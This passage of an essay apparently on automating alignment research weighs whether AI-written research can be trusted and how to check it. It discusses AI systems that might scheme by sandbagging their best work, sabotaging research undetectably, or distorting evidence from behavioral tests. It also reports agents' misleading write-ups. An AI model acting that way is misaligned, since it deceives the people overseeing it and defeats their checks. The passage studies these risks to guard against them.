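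Scalable oversight could help people judge difficult research better. They could also examine the system that produced the research, using tools that inspect its internals and studies of how its behavior carries over across tasks. But these methods all come from alignment research, so people may need the results they hoped an automated researcher would produce before they can trust it.

On a map, let R be a trustworthy automated researcher. R needs O and probably V. If people can't finish O and V without R, the three problems form a coupled block. If R would only speed up the work, O and V don't need R under the definition used for the eight-problem map, so there is no loop.

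Carlsmith gives several reasons why people can safely start using automated researchers. The first ones only have to match top experts, so nobody has to evaluate the work of a superintelligence yet. Developers can begin with empirical research, which people can already judge fairly well. They can do large amounts of this research to test oversight methods, study models' internals and look for signs of scheming. They can then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research. He is "cautiously optimistic" that reaching the first trustworthy automated researcher won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

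This amounts to splitting R into empirical research (R1) and conceptual research (R2). R1 needs only ordinary scientific checking, O and V may need R1, and R2 needs O and V. The loop appeared only because R combined the two kinds of research, and splitting them turns it into a chain.

The chain depends on R1 being as easy to check as Carlsmith expects. The 2026 experiments are a fair test of this because they concerned ordinary empirical machine learning. People caught the faults in the agents' work, and the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were confident or certain of their judgments. But those reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Owen and Bye had to check every result because the write-ups were misleading. If an expert needs two days to check a paper, ten experts can check 25 papers in a five-day week, however many the agents write. Expert time could then become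 the bottleneck even for research that people know how to evaluate.

Conference review won't fill the gap. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Scheming would make evaluation harder, because a system might hold back its best work or sabotage its research in ways designed to escape notice. Carlsmith suggests either using systems that don't scheme, perhaps because they pursue only short-term goals, or finding ways to detect and prevent scheming. A last resort would be to accept only work that people can check very thoroughly, while blocking the system's other opportunities to cause harm. He calls this option frightening and thinks developers should look for a different plan first, such as slowing AI development.

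Carlsmith wrote that models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming, and the first AI systems capable of alignment research might resemble them. This is less reassuring if models can tell when they are being tested, and he acknowledges that a scheming system could distort the evidence from studies of its behavior.

He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation for commercial reasons, because they face similar difficulties in automating biology or AI development. But their solutions might arrive too late for alignment, where undetected errors may do more damage. A funder who accepts his argument should pay for people and methods to check automated research, as well as more agents. For example, a grant could support a team that plants known errors in AI-written papers and measures how many of them reviewers find.

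### When to redraw the map

A group should recheck its map whenever a result removes the reason for a link. For example, OpenAI's October release included the discovery that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long a certain logic problem takes to solve, is false. Computer scientists had often assumed this hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. If a group left a cell blank because a cheating model "would have to solve a problem that takes exponential time", it should check whether that argument relied on the hypothesis.

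New AI models can change the map's estimates of time and chance of success without changing any links. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organization METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to when the estimates need updating. Teams could instead record how long they take to build a test model or check a proof, and revisit their estimates when that time falls by half.

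Results about what agents can't do go out of date especially quickly. New frontier models came out before Owen and Bye finished writing up their experiment. Funders should hesitate to use a test from the previous year as a reason to give up on a problem or to assume that only people can solve it.

Funding rounds are another good time to update the map. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first grants, long enough for a different problem to become the bottleneck. Funders could review the map just before making awards and again before paying later installments.

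A group can revise the map without starting over. Adding a ninth problem to an eight-problem map raises 16 new questions, which would take about half an hour at the pace described earlier. Moving researchers to a new problem takes far longer. If people who study models' internals need a year to become useful on H, and H will probably be the bottleneck for only six months, they should stay on their current problem.
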